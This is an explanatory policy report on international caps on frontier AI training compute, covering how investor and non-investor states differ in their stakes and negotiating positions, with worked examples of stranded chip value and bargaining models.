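# Investor states and non-investor states in bargaining over frontier compute caps

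## What is a frontier compute cap, and which states have public money at stake?

A frontier compute cap is an agreed upper limit on the computing power that goes into the most advanced AI systems. Researchers have proposed such caps so that governments could slow or pause AI development if they came to think it too dangerous. Most proposals are international, because a country that held back alone would risk falling behind its rivals. As of December 2026, no government appears to have formally proposed such a cap. Researchers and advocacy groups have written a small number of drafts, at least one of which includes a full set of treaty articles.

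If governments negotiate a cap, some will have more to lose than others, because they have put public money into the chips and data centres behind frontier AI. Most have put in little or nothing. That difference could affect who pushes for a cap and who asks for exemptions for what they have already built. It could also make a broad agreement easier or harder to reach. No such negotiation has taken place, so evidence on these effects has to come from bargaining theory and experiments, earlier treaties, and what governments now say about AI. Existing drafts of a cap and public data on chips give a fairly good but incomplete picture of what a cap would limit and whose money it would affect.

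### Compute, and why the limits fall on chips

Compute is the processing power that specialised chips in data centres supply to train and run AI systems. It is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, treats the total FLOP in a training run as a key determinant of what the model can do, which is why so many proposals limit that number. The totals are very large, so people write them as powers of ten, where 10^25 is ten times 10^24.

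Hardware speed is a separate quantity, measured in FLOP per second. The usual reference point is Nvidia's H100 chip. By the conversion in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), a thousand H100s perform about 10^18 operations per second. Running at full speed for a day, they would perform a little under 10^23 operations.

Training, the long computation that produces a model, takes far more chips than inference, which is running the model to answer questions. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train, while a cluster of only a few can run it. To stop a dangerous model from being created, a government therefore has to watch only a few very large sites, rather than the many small ones where people could use the model once it exists. Most proposals target training for this reason,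 and several would let people keep using today's models.

The chips are hard to make, and few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, identify the bottlenecks: the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, the Dutch firm ASML alone builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines required, and three companies supply the high-bandwidth memory. An inspector with access to a handful of factories can count nearly all the chips produced. Big data centres are also conspicuous. A site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling plant that satellites can detect. But a hundred H100s fit in a shipping container that looks ordinary from outside.

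Ideas have no factory and no cooling towers. The weights of a top open model, meaning the numbers that make up the trained system, come to about one terabyte, and Barnett doubts that a state could ever prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. Better algorithms are just as hard to take back, and they eat away at any fixed cap. The estimates that Barnett collects for how fast the compute behind a given capability falls range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At the slow end, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 10^24 in about two years. At the fast end it would take seven months. A cap that stayed at one number would let through steadily more capable models, so Barnett wants restrictions on some AI research as well. (Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt to frontier development, and helped write the strictest of the drafts below.)

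Even the count of chips is incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research institute Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the buildings for only 15%. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, and a determined search would find more, but Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips may be unaccounted for.

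### Four things a cap could limit

The simplest cap is a ceiling on a single training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes prohibiting any run above 10^24 FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for any run above 10^22 FLOP. Further training of an existing model would have a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP, because otherwise a developer could get around the cap by spreading a model's training over several runs.

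A second approach limits the speed of a cluster, the group of linked chips that does the computing. This limit interacts with a limit on each run's total FLOP, because total FLOP is speed multiplied by time. *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, combines a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP per run with a ceiling of 10^19 FLOP per second per cluster, or roughly 10,000 H100s. A cluster at that speed limit would need about three years at full theoretical speed to reach the run limit, so in practice the cluster limit would be the tighter constraint. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, also from 2025, has the same ceiling on runs but allows clusters ten times as fast, which could reach that ceiling in about four months.

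The distinction matters a good deal to data centre owners, because a ceiling on training runs leaves a large site free to serve customers, while a ceiling on cluster size rules out part of the site as built, whatever its use. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* describes a variant that falls between the two, a limit on the total FLOP each developer may use in each period. A developer would gain nothing under that rule by splitting one big run into several small ones.

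Other proposals limit the share of compute that goes into making AI more capable, rather than the total amount. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies disclose how they divide their compute, that auditors check the figures, and that research on new capabilities be limited to, for example, 15%. In their worked example of a company today, it gets 64%. They give a rough estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up AI research, by a year. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, had outlined a related rule in August. *How to pace the US frontier* would require companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, leaving 5% for everything else. Both rules apply to companies, and the August version is explicitly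 domestic, though it suggests that the same tools could later work between countries. Of the four kinds of cap, a share rule restricts chip owners the least, since they can keep every chip running.

The last kind limits a whole country's stock of compute or how fast that stock grows. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. According to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, nations in this scenario limit compute growth to one doubling a year through cap-and-trade, which lets a country below its limit sell the unused part to another. The world's compute capacity grew about 2.6-fold in the past year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so one doubling a year would slow the build-out but not come close to stopping it.

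Governments have written compute thresholds into their own rules, but they have never agreed on a ceiling. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models above 10^25 FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reports on very large training runs and clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that neither included an independent technical means of checking what developers reported. The closest thing to a cap on countries was the AI diffusion rule, a US export rule issued in January 2025 and dropped a few months later. According to Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*, companies based in a middle tier of countries needed authorisation for each country where they built. They could buy at most 100,000 H100s or the equivalent by the end of 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027. The aim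 was to keep those countries at least a year behind the frontier. The rule was far from an agreed cap, since the United States would have imposed the limit on others but not on itself, but it shows that a government can define a ceiling in chips and apply it to a particular place.

### How the proposed limits compare with today's models

Koopmanschap and Barten looked at eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that four specify a strict limit on training. The other four deal mainly with verification and don't specify a number. The last column compares each limit with the compute used to train Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. That training run used about 5×10^26 FLOP and is the largest known in Epoch AI's published data summary.

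| Proposal | Prohibited training run | Licence or monitoring from | Limits on a cluster | Grok 4 as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | above 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | monitoring above 16 H100s | 500 |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | above 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given | 50 |
| Miotti and colleagues | above 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | licence from 10^17 FLOP/s, ban above 10^19 | 0.5 |
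| Aguirre | above 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | licence from 10^18 FLOP/s, ban above 10^20 | 0.5 |

The loosest limit is a thousand times the strictest, so the two are different policies. A cap at 10^24 FLOP would amount to a halt, because it would forbid any new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which both came out in 2025 and are now well behind the frontier. By the figures that Scher and colleagues use, those models took about 4×10^24 and 5×10^24 FLOP.

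It is hard to say whether 10^27 lies above or below the present frontier. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which means it doubles roughly every five months. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so if the trend held, some developer should have passed 10^27 around the end of that year. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a guess of 1.3×10^27 for the largest models of 2026. The number of very large runs also seems to be rising fast. Epoch AI dates the first model above 10^26 to February 2025 and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

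However, Anthropic recently disclosed that most of the Claude models it released this year used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and many used considerably less, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Some of them still advanced the frontier of capabilities. If that is typical, a limit of 10^27 FLOP would miss many of the models it is meant to catch, and the lower limits look less extreme than they did a year ago. But this is one company's statement, and a few models may have used more.

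### What counts as a public stake

A cap at any of these levels would change the value of chips and data centres. A government's public stake is what it would gain or lose from that change. An investor state is one whose government, state-owned companies or sovereign funds have substantial investments in AI compute, while a non-investor state has little or no public money in it. A cap would not affect all forms of investment in the same way.

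Direct ownership is the simplest form of exposure. If the state or a company it controls owns the data centre, any fall in the value of the chips is a public loss. A sovereign fund, which invests a state's savings, is exposed indirectly through its shares in a chip designer, a cloud company or an AI developer. It can usually sell listed shares in an afternoon, much faster than anyone could sell a half-finished data centre. Loans and guarantees cost the treasury nothing until the borrower fails to pay, so the loss could range from nothing under a mild cap to the whole sum under a severe one.

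Once a government has paid a subsidy, most of the money is gone, but the industry it hoped to get in return is still at risk. Hosting brings in tax and electricity revenue, which depends on the chips staying busy, whoever owns them. A host country might therefore lose little revenue if a site stopped training models and served customers instead.

The United States recently added a kind of financial stake that fits none of these categories. In December 2025, President Trump announced that American companies could sell high-end chips, including Nvidia's H200, to China in exchange for the government receiving 25% of the revenue (FDD, 2025). Regulations followed in January 2026. According to Fudan University, Reuters later reported that the Commerce Department had approved purchases by around ten Chinese companies, up to 75,000 chips each. The US government earns money on each chip it allows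 to be sold and would lose that income under any agreement that cut the trade, even though it owns neither the chips nor the buildings that house them.

That revenue is small compared with what private American firms have at stake. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, against about 10% in China. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71% of the global total at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. A country can therefore be heavily exposed to a cap while having comparatively little public money in the assets. Norway is nearly the reverse case, since it hosts little of the world's AI compute but its sovereign fund owns shares in most of the large listed companies that build or buy it.

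China is harder to classify because an outsider cannot easily tell where state backing ends. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes national programmes for everything from chips and computing infrastructure to applications, and state-owned telecom operators run large data centres. But private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent also hold a great deal of compute.

The table sorts eight states by the form of their stake. Only the United States row has a figure for a government's own claim on AI compute. The other rows list well-known holdings and announced deals without amounts, so the table can't be used to rank the states by the size of their stakes.

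| State | Main form of public stake | Example |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Share of chip revenue, some equity | 25% of revenue from H200 sales to China; shares in the chipmaker Intel |
| China | State-owned companies, subsidies | Data centres of the state telecom operators |
| United Arab Emirates | State-backed investment companies | MGX of Abu Dhabi, a founding investor in the US data-centre venture Stargate |
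| Norway | Sovereign fund | Shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet |
| Singapore | State-owned investors | Temasek's membership of the AI Infrastructure Partnership, a data-centre investment group |
| France | Public investment bank, state-owned electricity | Bpifrance's stake in the AI developer Mistral |
| Kenya | Hoped-for tax and energy revenue | A geothermal-powered data centre that Microsoft and the Emirati firm G42 announced in 2024 |
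| Moldova | Little or none in frontier compute | None |

States are investors to different degrees, as the middle rows show. Norway's fund could take large paper losses if a cap lowered technology share prices, but it holds thousands of investments and can sell its shares in AI companies. The Emirates have tied a national strategy to the AI industry. Kenya has committed little money so far, but a cap that froze construction worldwide would deny it a data centre it hopes to host.

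## How does public investment change what a state wants from a cap?

A government that owns AI chips could lose money under a cap, but it wouldn't necessarily oppose every cap. Some kinds of cap would make its chips more valuable, and the chips are only part of what the country would gain or lose. Nobody has added up these gains and losses for a real government. The best sources are simple models, market data on chips, and studies of environmental treaties, where people have argued for decades about who should pay for a limit.

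### What a state gains and loses

The comparison is between a world with the cap and the same world without it. A state's gain from the cap is:

*risk removed − stranded value − profits forgone ± change in position against rivals + side payments*

The risk removed is the fall in the probability of a catastrophe, multiplied by what that catastrophe would cost the country. Stranded value is the part of an asset's remaining worth that the rule destroys, after whatever the owner can recover by putting it to another use. Profits forgone are the earnings from chips and models that the state or its companies would have bought or built later. (The future earnings of chips they already own belong under stranded value. A chip is worth what it will earn, so including those earnings in both places would count the same loss twice.)

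A cap also saves money that would have gone into the race. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a pause between two leading AI powers, counts lower development costs and lower risk as gains to each side. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, puts the cost of a frontier training run at about $1.5 billion in 2026 and between $18 billion and $38 billion by 2030. A state should subtract those costs from the profits it forgoes, and for some developers the result could be negative.

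Suppose a country has a yearly output of $500 billion, roughly that of the United Arab Emirates, and its government would lose $12 billion on its chips under a cap. If the government counts a catastrophe as a loss of ten years of output, or $5 trillion, the cap is worth accepting if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by about a quarter of a percentage point. A government that takes the warnings about AI seriously would therefore give the chip losses little weight, but for one that puts the risk near zero, even a small stake is a reason to refuse.

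That calculation assumes the cap would fail unless this country joined. Usually a state benefits from the reduced risk whether or not it joins, but takes the loss on its own chips only if it joins. An investor state could therefore sincerely want a cap and still prefer one that binds everyone else, or one that exempts its existing facilities.

The change in position is different because one state's gain is its rival's loss. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each choose either to race towards superintelligence, at an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause. When the two are almost level and neither fears a loss of control very much, both race. When one is well ahead, it may be willing to pause while the other keeps racing to catch up. Both pause once they consider a loss of control bad enough.

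In the model, compute enters only as part of the capability gap, with no separate term for money spent on chips, so public investment matters by moving a state towards the front. The model also implies that the state in front can be more willing to pause than the state behind, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the value of the investment that a pause would strand.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, work out when a state would keep an agreement rather than cheat. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

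*U × (1 − p) × q < 1*

where U is the value of winning an AI race, p is the probability that the race ends in catastrophe, and q is the cheater's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. With U at 1.5 and p at 10%, the agreement holds if q is below 74%. The same condition applies to joining. A leader with an 80% chance of winning would stay out on those numbers, since 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 comes to 1.08, but it would join if it put the risk of catastrophe at 17%.

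Losses on stranded compute would lower the value of cooperating, which is the 1 on the right-hand side. If they lowered it by 5%, the agreement would hold only for q below 70%. Side payments would raise it, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that a laggard could offer the leader concessions for this reason. They also assume that losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe, which they concede is unrealistic and makes cheating look less tempting than it might be.

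### Money already spent

A rational government ignores what it has already spent. If it bought $40 billion of chips two years ago, that money is gone with or without a cap. It considers only how much the cap would reduce the chips' future earnings. A state that paid twice as much as another for the same chips therefore has no more at stake.

Chip owners already think this way when they set prices. Matsuoka compares what different owners spend to move a petabyte of data through their chips' memory, a measure of the work of answering users. A newcomer buying current chips in 2026 has to charge about $0.174 per petabyte to cover its costs. The owner of an old fleet of H100s can leave out the purchase price and break even at $0.054. Such chips are worth running as long as they bring in more than the cost of power and upkeep.

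Official accounts are therefore a poor guide to what an owner can still lose. According to Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (2026), the short-term rent for Nvidia's A100, a chip announced in 2020, rose 20% between March and September 2026. The share of listed A100 capacity with a paying customer rose from 74% to 90%. A government that had written its A100s down to zero could still lose their rental value.

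Market prices don't capture every kind of loss either. Matsuoka treats the machines of national laboratories and government agencies as a separate class, because their owners buy them to carry out a mission and don't have to recover the cost from customers. A government may be very reluctant to switch off a research supercomputer, even one that earns nothing.

Governments often still defend money they have already spent, and they can have good reasons, such as avoiding blame. If a state-owned data centre has to shut down, a minister must explain the purchase price to parliament, and it is hard to win credit for preventing a catastrophe. The shutdown can therefore hurt the people in office much more than it hurts the country.

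Debt makes the loss from a cap more urgent. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) describes a $5 billion loan to xAI that lets the lenders take over its 200,000-chip Colossus cluster and rent it out until they are repaid. If a state had guaranteed a loan like that and a cap cut the rent the chips could earn, its finance ministry would have to cover the shortfall that year. The debt would not add to the country's total loss, because the interest is due either way and the missing rent already counts as stranded value.

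The investment also benefits groups such as construction workers, the local utility and the companies that get cheap computing. These groups know they benefit and can organise to lobby. A state-owned operator may not even need to lobby, since the ministry that owns it may well have a seat in the negotiations.

### A $40 billion fleet under two kinds of cap

Suppose a state-owned company buys chips for $40 billion, and their value falls by $8 billion a year until it reaches zero after five years. After two years, the chips are worth $24 billion. A cap on training runs then takes effect and idles 30% of them, worth $7.2 billion. The company recovers 60% of that value by selling or renting out the idle chips for other uses, and loses the remaining $2.9 billion or so.

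Now suppose the cap limits the country's total stock of compute instead, and the company has to switch off half of its $24 billion of chips. It loses the full $12 billion because no other use of those chips is legal. That is four times what it would lose on the same chips under the training ceiling. A state with only $10 billion of chips would lose $5 billion under this cap, so it would have more reason to object than a state with $24 billion of chips facing the training ceiling.

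The 60% is the least certain number in the example. Banks and investors put a lower value on Nvidia's chips than Nvidia does, according to Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026). McNulty points out that a used cluster's value depends on how its owner set it up and on whether the engineers who know its quirks are still there. If the company recovered only 30%, it would lose $5 billion under the training ceiling rather than $2.9 billion.

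A small test came in November 2026, when new US rules restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in other countries' data centres. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reported that Asian data centres began looking for American customers and that rents for Nvidia's B300 fell. A day later, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) described thousands of B300s that had reportedly gone up for sale. The chips worked as well as before and there were other customers, but they paid less. The rules may not explain the whole fall, since *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* (The Information, 2026) describes a sudden oversupply in the same weeks.

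A worldwide ceiling on training would push far more chips onto the market at once. That would lower the recovery rate and also reduce the value of the chips never used for training. If those chips, the other 70% of the fleet, lost a tenth of their value, the company would lose a further $1.7 billion, for a total of about $4.6 billion.

The lifetime of the chips matters too. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) finds that chips physically last seven to nine years and that the large cloud companies write them off over six, while sceptics think three years is more realistic. Matsuoka uses four years. The table repeats the example for several lifetimes, with the cap always taking effect after two years.

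| Years until the chips are worth nothing | Value after two years | Loss under the training ceiling | Loss under the stock cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $13.3 billion | $1.6 billion | $6.7 billion |
| 4 | $20.0 billion | $2.4 billion | $10.0 billion |
| 5 | $24.0 billion | $2.9 billion | $12.0 billion |
| 6 | $26.7 billion | $3.2 billion | $13.3 billion |

Three years now looks too short for a chip's useful life. Zeoli cites a US research cluster whose operators replaced six of more than a thousand cards, or under 1% a year. The cloud company CoreWeave has signed contracts for its A100s that run into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* (2026). However, Zeoli also argues that a chip earns most of its money early. If so, its value falls faster at first than the table assumes, and a late cap strands less of it.

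Even at the longer lifetimes, the stake shrinks quickly once a state stops buying. In the five-year case the fleet is worth $8 billion after four years, and the training ceiling would cost its owner only about $1 billion. To keep the fleet's value at $24 billion, the company would have to spend $8 billion on new chips every year. Oil reserves are very different, because they can stay in the ground for decades and still be worth fighting for. A government that wanted to be free to accept a cap in 2030 could get most of the way there by slowing its purchases now. (Buildings and grid connections last longer than chips, but they can also house other kinds of computing.)

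### How interests turn into negotiating positions

The payoff describes what a state would want if it did the sums. Political scientists have looked at whether something like it explains what states ask for in environmental negotiations. The best-known attempt is by Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (1994), in *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy*. They sort countries by how vulnerable they are to the damage and by how much it would cost them to cut their own pollution:

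| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| **Low cost of cutting pollution** | Bystander | Pusher |
| **High cost of cutting pollution** | Dragger | Intermediate |

Pushers demand strict rules, draggers resist them, and bystanders and intermediates fall in between. For a compute cap, the obvious counterpart of vulnerability is how much danger a government sees in AI, and the counterpart of pollution costs is stranded value plus forgone profits. More public investment raises those costs and moves a state down the table, where it ends up as a dragger if it sees little danger in AI or an intermediate if it sees a lot.

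Sprinz and Vaahtoranta measure costs as a share of national output, which makes smaller economies look more exposed to the same loss. A loss of $12 billion is about 2.4% of a year's output for a country with an economy the size of the Emirates', but about 0.04% for the United States. So the country with the most chips won't necessarily resist a cap hardest.

The scheme has a mixed record. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002) report in *National Self-interest* that its predictions largely held in the negotiations over the ozone layer. On acid rain it explained the pushers well, but countries in the other three groups mostly stayed passive, whatever the scheme predicted. Rowlands (1995) applied it to climate change and found that 11 of 24 countries behaved as expected. Since he distinguished three kinds of response, random guessing would have got about eight right.

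Sprinz and Vaahtoranta also describe interviews with experts in five industrialised countries, which suggest that the scheme leaves out political leadership and international pressure. Concern about damage and cost mattered as they expected, but political leaders in the Netherlands, Germany and Japan pushed for cuts regardless of either, and international pressure influenced Britain and Japan.

It is uncertain how well the scheme applies to AI. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta note that it sorts countries better when they differ widely on both measures. Acid rain damaged some countries' forests far more than others', whereas Roussel and colleagues treat a loss of control over superintelligence as a disaster for everyone. If all states faced about the same danger, their positions would depend more on cost, and public investment would matter more than pollution costs did in the ozone talks. But governments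 act on the danger they perceive, and their perception can change quickly. West Germany changed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s after learning how badly its forests were damaged.

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta treat each state as a single actor. Colgan, Green and Hale (2021), in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, see climate politics within a state as a contest between people who own assets that cause warming, such as oil fields, and people who own assets that warming threatens, such as coastal property. Each side wants policies that protect the value of its assets. Owners of more valuable assets also have more power, because they can pay for lobbying and because politicians hesitate to damage an important industry even when nobody lobbies them.

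The theory is dynamic because a policy that lowers the value of oil fields also weakens the people who would fight the next policy, while a subsidy for oil fields strengthens them. When an owner could lose everything, and the asset is central to their way of life, the usual bargaining over who gets how much becomes what Colgan and colleagues call existential politics. It also matters how easily an owner can move their wealth out of the asset. They treat Norway as an exception to the rule that oil countries resist climate policy, partly because it has moved its oil wealth into a fund that can invest in anything.

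Colgan and colleagues support their theory with examples rather than a systematic test. The owners of fossil assets behave much as it predicts. The five largest private oil companies spend more than $200 million a year on climate lobbying, and Saudi Arabia has worked to undermine scientific reports that would hurt its main export. The theory looks weaker in its prediction that the owners of assets threatened by climate change will organise too. Colgan and colleagues could point to a 2017 letter supporting the Paris Agreement from investors holding $22 trillion, but exposed owners have mostly failed to mobilise, as van 't Klooster and Hochstenbach (2026) point out. Banks and insurers still help to finance fossil fuels, ski resorts have rarely become centres of climate activism, and US coastal states at high risk keep voting for politicians who deny climate change.

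With AI, that imbalance could be greater. The owners of frontier data centres are few, rich and easy to organise. A catastrophe would threaten almost everything else people own, so no one group has a special reason to act. Public investment adds the state to the owners' side. If power follows asset values, as Colgan and colleagues assume, each year of public building makes a cap harder to pass. But chips lose their value quickly, so this power also fades faster than an oil company's.

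The kind of cap also matters. A training ceiling that lets a data centre keep serving customers leads to a dispute about money, which a government can settle with compensation. But if a cap on total stock would close the national champion's only large site, the dispute is over whether the company survives.

### When a cap makes existing chips more valuable

Some caps can benefit chip owners. Suppose a cap stops anyone from adding to the world's stock of compute but leaves existing chips running. If demand keeps growing, customers will pay more to rent those chips, which makes the chips more valuable. A 10% rise in value would add $2.4 billion to the $24 billion fleet.

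An owner could profit from a cap that switched off half of everyone's chips, as long as the remaining half more than doubled in value. Broadly, that happens when demand is inelastic, meaning that a 1% rise in price reduces the quantity customers want to buy by less than 1%. A ceiling on training instead lowers rents, because it frees chips to serve customers. The cap that looks most destructive in the worked example could therefore be the most profitable for the owner, if it binds everyone equally.

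Recent restrictions give some idea of how strong this effect can be. According to Downing (2026), *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, the black-market price of a rack of B300s reached $2.8 million in November 2026 as China's legal routes to Nvidia's chips narrowed. In the same month, B300 rents fell for the Asian data centres that were looking for new customers. Restrictions on Chinese access can make a chip more expensive for buyers who are shut out and cheaper where it has lost customers. A state's attitude to a cap could depend on which of these markets its own chips would end up in.

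Established owners have an advantage over newcomers even without a cap. Matsuoka estimates that a newcomer's costs were 3.2 times those of the cheapest old fleet in 2026. The ratio falls to 1.9 in 2027, then rises to between three and more than four by the end of the decade. A newcomer can join the established owners only by surviving several years of losses until it has paid off its own chips. A cap that barred new entrants would prevent newcomers from doing this.

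The advantage would not last forever. If the cap also banned replacements, the established fleets would wear out and their owners would have nothing left to rent. The owners should want a rule that lets them replace old chips but keeps others from building fleets. Better software also threatens the advantage. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), an economic model of scarcity under AI automation, shows that a fixed stock of compute earns extra profit only if there is more work than the chips can do. Matsuoka assumes that the amount of data a chip must move to produce each piece of text falls by 30% a year. If demand grew more slowly than efficiency, both the scarcity and the extra profit would disappear.

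Not every investor state would share in the gain. A government that owns data centres would receive the higher rents directly, while one that only hosts private data centres would have to tax their owners to get a share. Under a freeze on the world's stock of compute, the US government would lose its cut of chip sales to China even as American cloud companies profited.

Countries that sell the technology needed to enforce a cap might also want it to be strict. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta found that countries hoping to sell pollution-control technology favoured tougher rules on ozone and acid rain. For compute, the equivalent would be a country whose companies make chips that let owners prove how they used them.

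Some owners may support a mild cap to avoid a harsher one. Colgan and colleagues interpret Exxon's support for a small carbon tax this way, and note that companies sometimes back a costly rule because it will cost their competitors more. An investor state's support for a compute cap would therefore not prove that it was worried about AI. A state that has finished building while its rivals are still building has the strongest commercial reason to back a freeze, and a state halfway through construction has the least to gain.

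## Would states without compute investments push for caps?

A state with no money in AI compute would lose no investment to a cap, and it shares whatever danger frontier AI poses. In the scheme from environmental politics, that makes it a pusher if it takes the danger seriously and a bystander if it doesn't. So far nearly all such states have been bystanders. No government in Africa, Asia or Latin America appears to have called for a limit on compute, and their statements on AI in 2025 and 2026 are mostly about getting more compute. To judge whether that could change, we have to rely on arguments about their interests and on three earlier campaigns, against nuclear weapons, whaling and deep-sea mining, in which states tried to ban an asset they didn't have.

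### Why they might want a cap

A UN scientific panel reported in July 2026 that the United States and China together have about 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Most other countries would lose little today under a cap, and it would hold back the two countries that could come to dominate them.

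Some people in these countries already describe the problem this way. Nighat Dad, a Pakistani lawyer who has advised the UN on AI, says in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that the brakes are in the hands of "a handful of AI companies and the few governments that host them". *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026), a commentary in Modern Diplomacy, warns that middle-income states, including those of Latin America, could host data centres without gaining any say over the technology. However, neither source is a government statement or includes a call for a cap.

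The closest evidence of government positions comes from military AI. In 2023 more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states met in Costa Rica and called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, which few of them were building. That suggests they will back a limit on AI when they can picture the harm and have no industry to protect. Support for a compute cap is harder to win, because the same chips that might train a dangerous model also run the services these countries want.

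Scher and colleagues expect other countries to sign their proposed halt once they understand the risks better. However, they picture a coalition led by the United States, which a small state could join without having pushed for it.

### The Vassal's Wager

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, a summary of a longer paper, argues in more detail that these countries should fear the race. It focuses on "middle powers", countries with some international influence that are far behind the United States and China in AI. Some investor states, such as the Emirates, are middle powers, but the argument is stronger for countries with no compute.

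The argument is that once AI can do most of the work of AI research, the best AI also improves fastest, so the leader's advantage keeps growing until it can overpower every other country. The superpowers foresee this and race, with heavy state backing. The race ends in one of three ways: one side wins and dominates everyone, people lose control of the AI, or a superpower that is falling behind attacks its rival's AI programme and starts a major war. An attack is likely only if progress is predictable or visible enough for the lagging superpower to know it is running out of time.

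A middle power can't compete at this scale or stop the superpowers from competing. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could withhold equipment or chips, but the superpowers would probably build their own supply chains within a few years. A middle power with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but the threat isn't very believable because it is hard to say which step in AI research would justify a nuclear strike.

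The remaining option is to ally with one superpower and hope that it wins, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". This works only if the patron builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it and avoids a ruinous war. Even then, the ally has no recourse if the patron ignores its sovereignty.

Several things have to go right for the ally to end up safe and independent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the patron has a 50% chance of winning, an 85% chance of keeping control (in line with the 15% risk of catastrophe that Roussel and colleagues assume) and a 90% chance of avoiding war. If all three happen, it has an 80% chance of respecting its ally's sovereignty. The ally's overall chance of ending up safe and independent is then about 31%.

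Those odds make a cap look attractive, but campaigning for one could annoy the patron. If campaigning lowered the chance of respectful treatment from 80% to 70%, the wager would succeed only 27% of the time. Suppose also that a working cap would keep the ally safe and independent with 90% probability, and that no cap will happen unless somebody campaigns. Campaigning is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a cap by at least six percentage points. Thirty countries acting together might manage that, but Moldova alone could not, so a government could accept the whole argument and still not campaign.

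The argument is also open to doubt because it depends heavily on AI automating its own research. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* acknowledges that the future is much harder to predict if progress levels off before then. In that case, middle powers would still face new weapons, mass manipulation and the loss of economic leverage to foreign AI companies, but a cap on training would be a less obvious answer to those problems.

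Forethought, a research group, recommends nearly the opposite strategy. It thinks the United States will probably develop superintelligence first but needs help to be sure of beating China, so countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea should help and bargain for good terms in return. The Emirates have done something similar. Chatham House describes how Abu Dhabi used its capital, energy and location to get access to advanced American models, and calls it "a valued partner, not a vassal state". A country without money, chips or spare electricity has much less to bargain with. The Vassal's Wager is therefore worst for the poorest non-investor states, which are also the least able to affect the race.

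### Why most of them have not asked for one

Governments without much compute mainly say that they want some. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. (The ranking covers all governments, and a government that puts safety second is not necessarily against it.)

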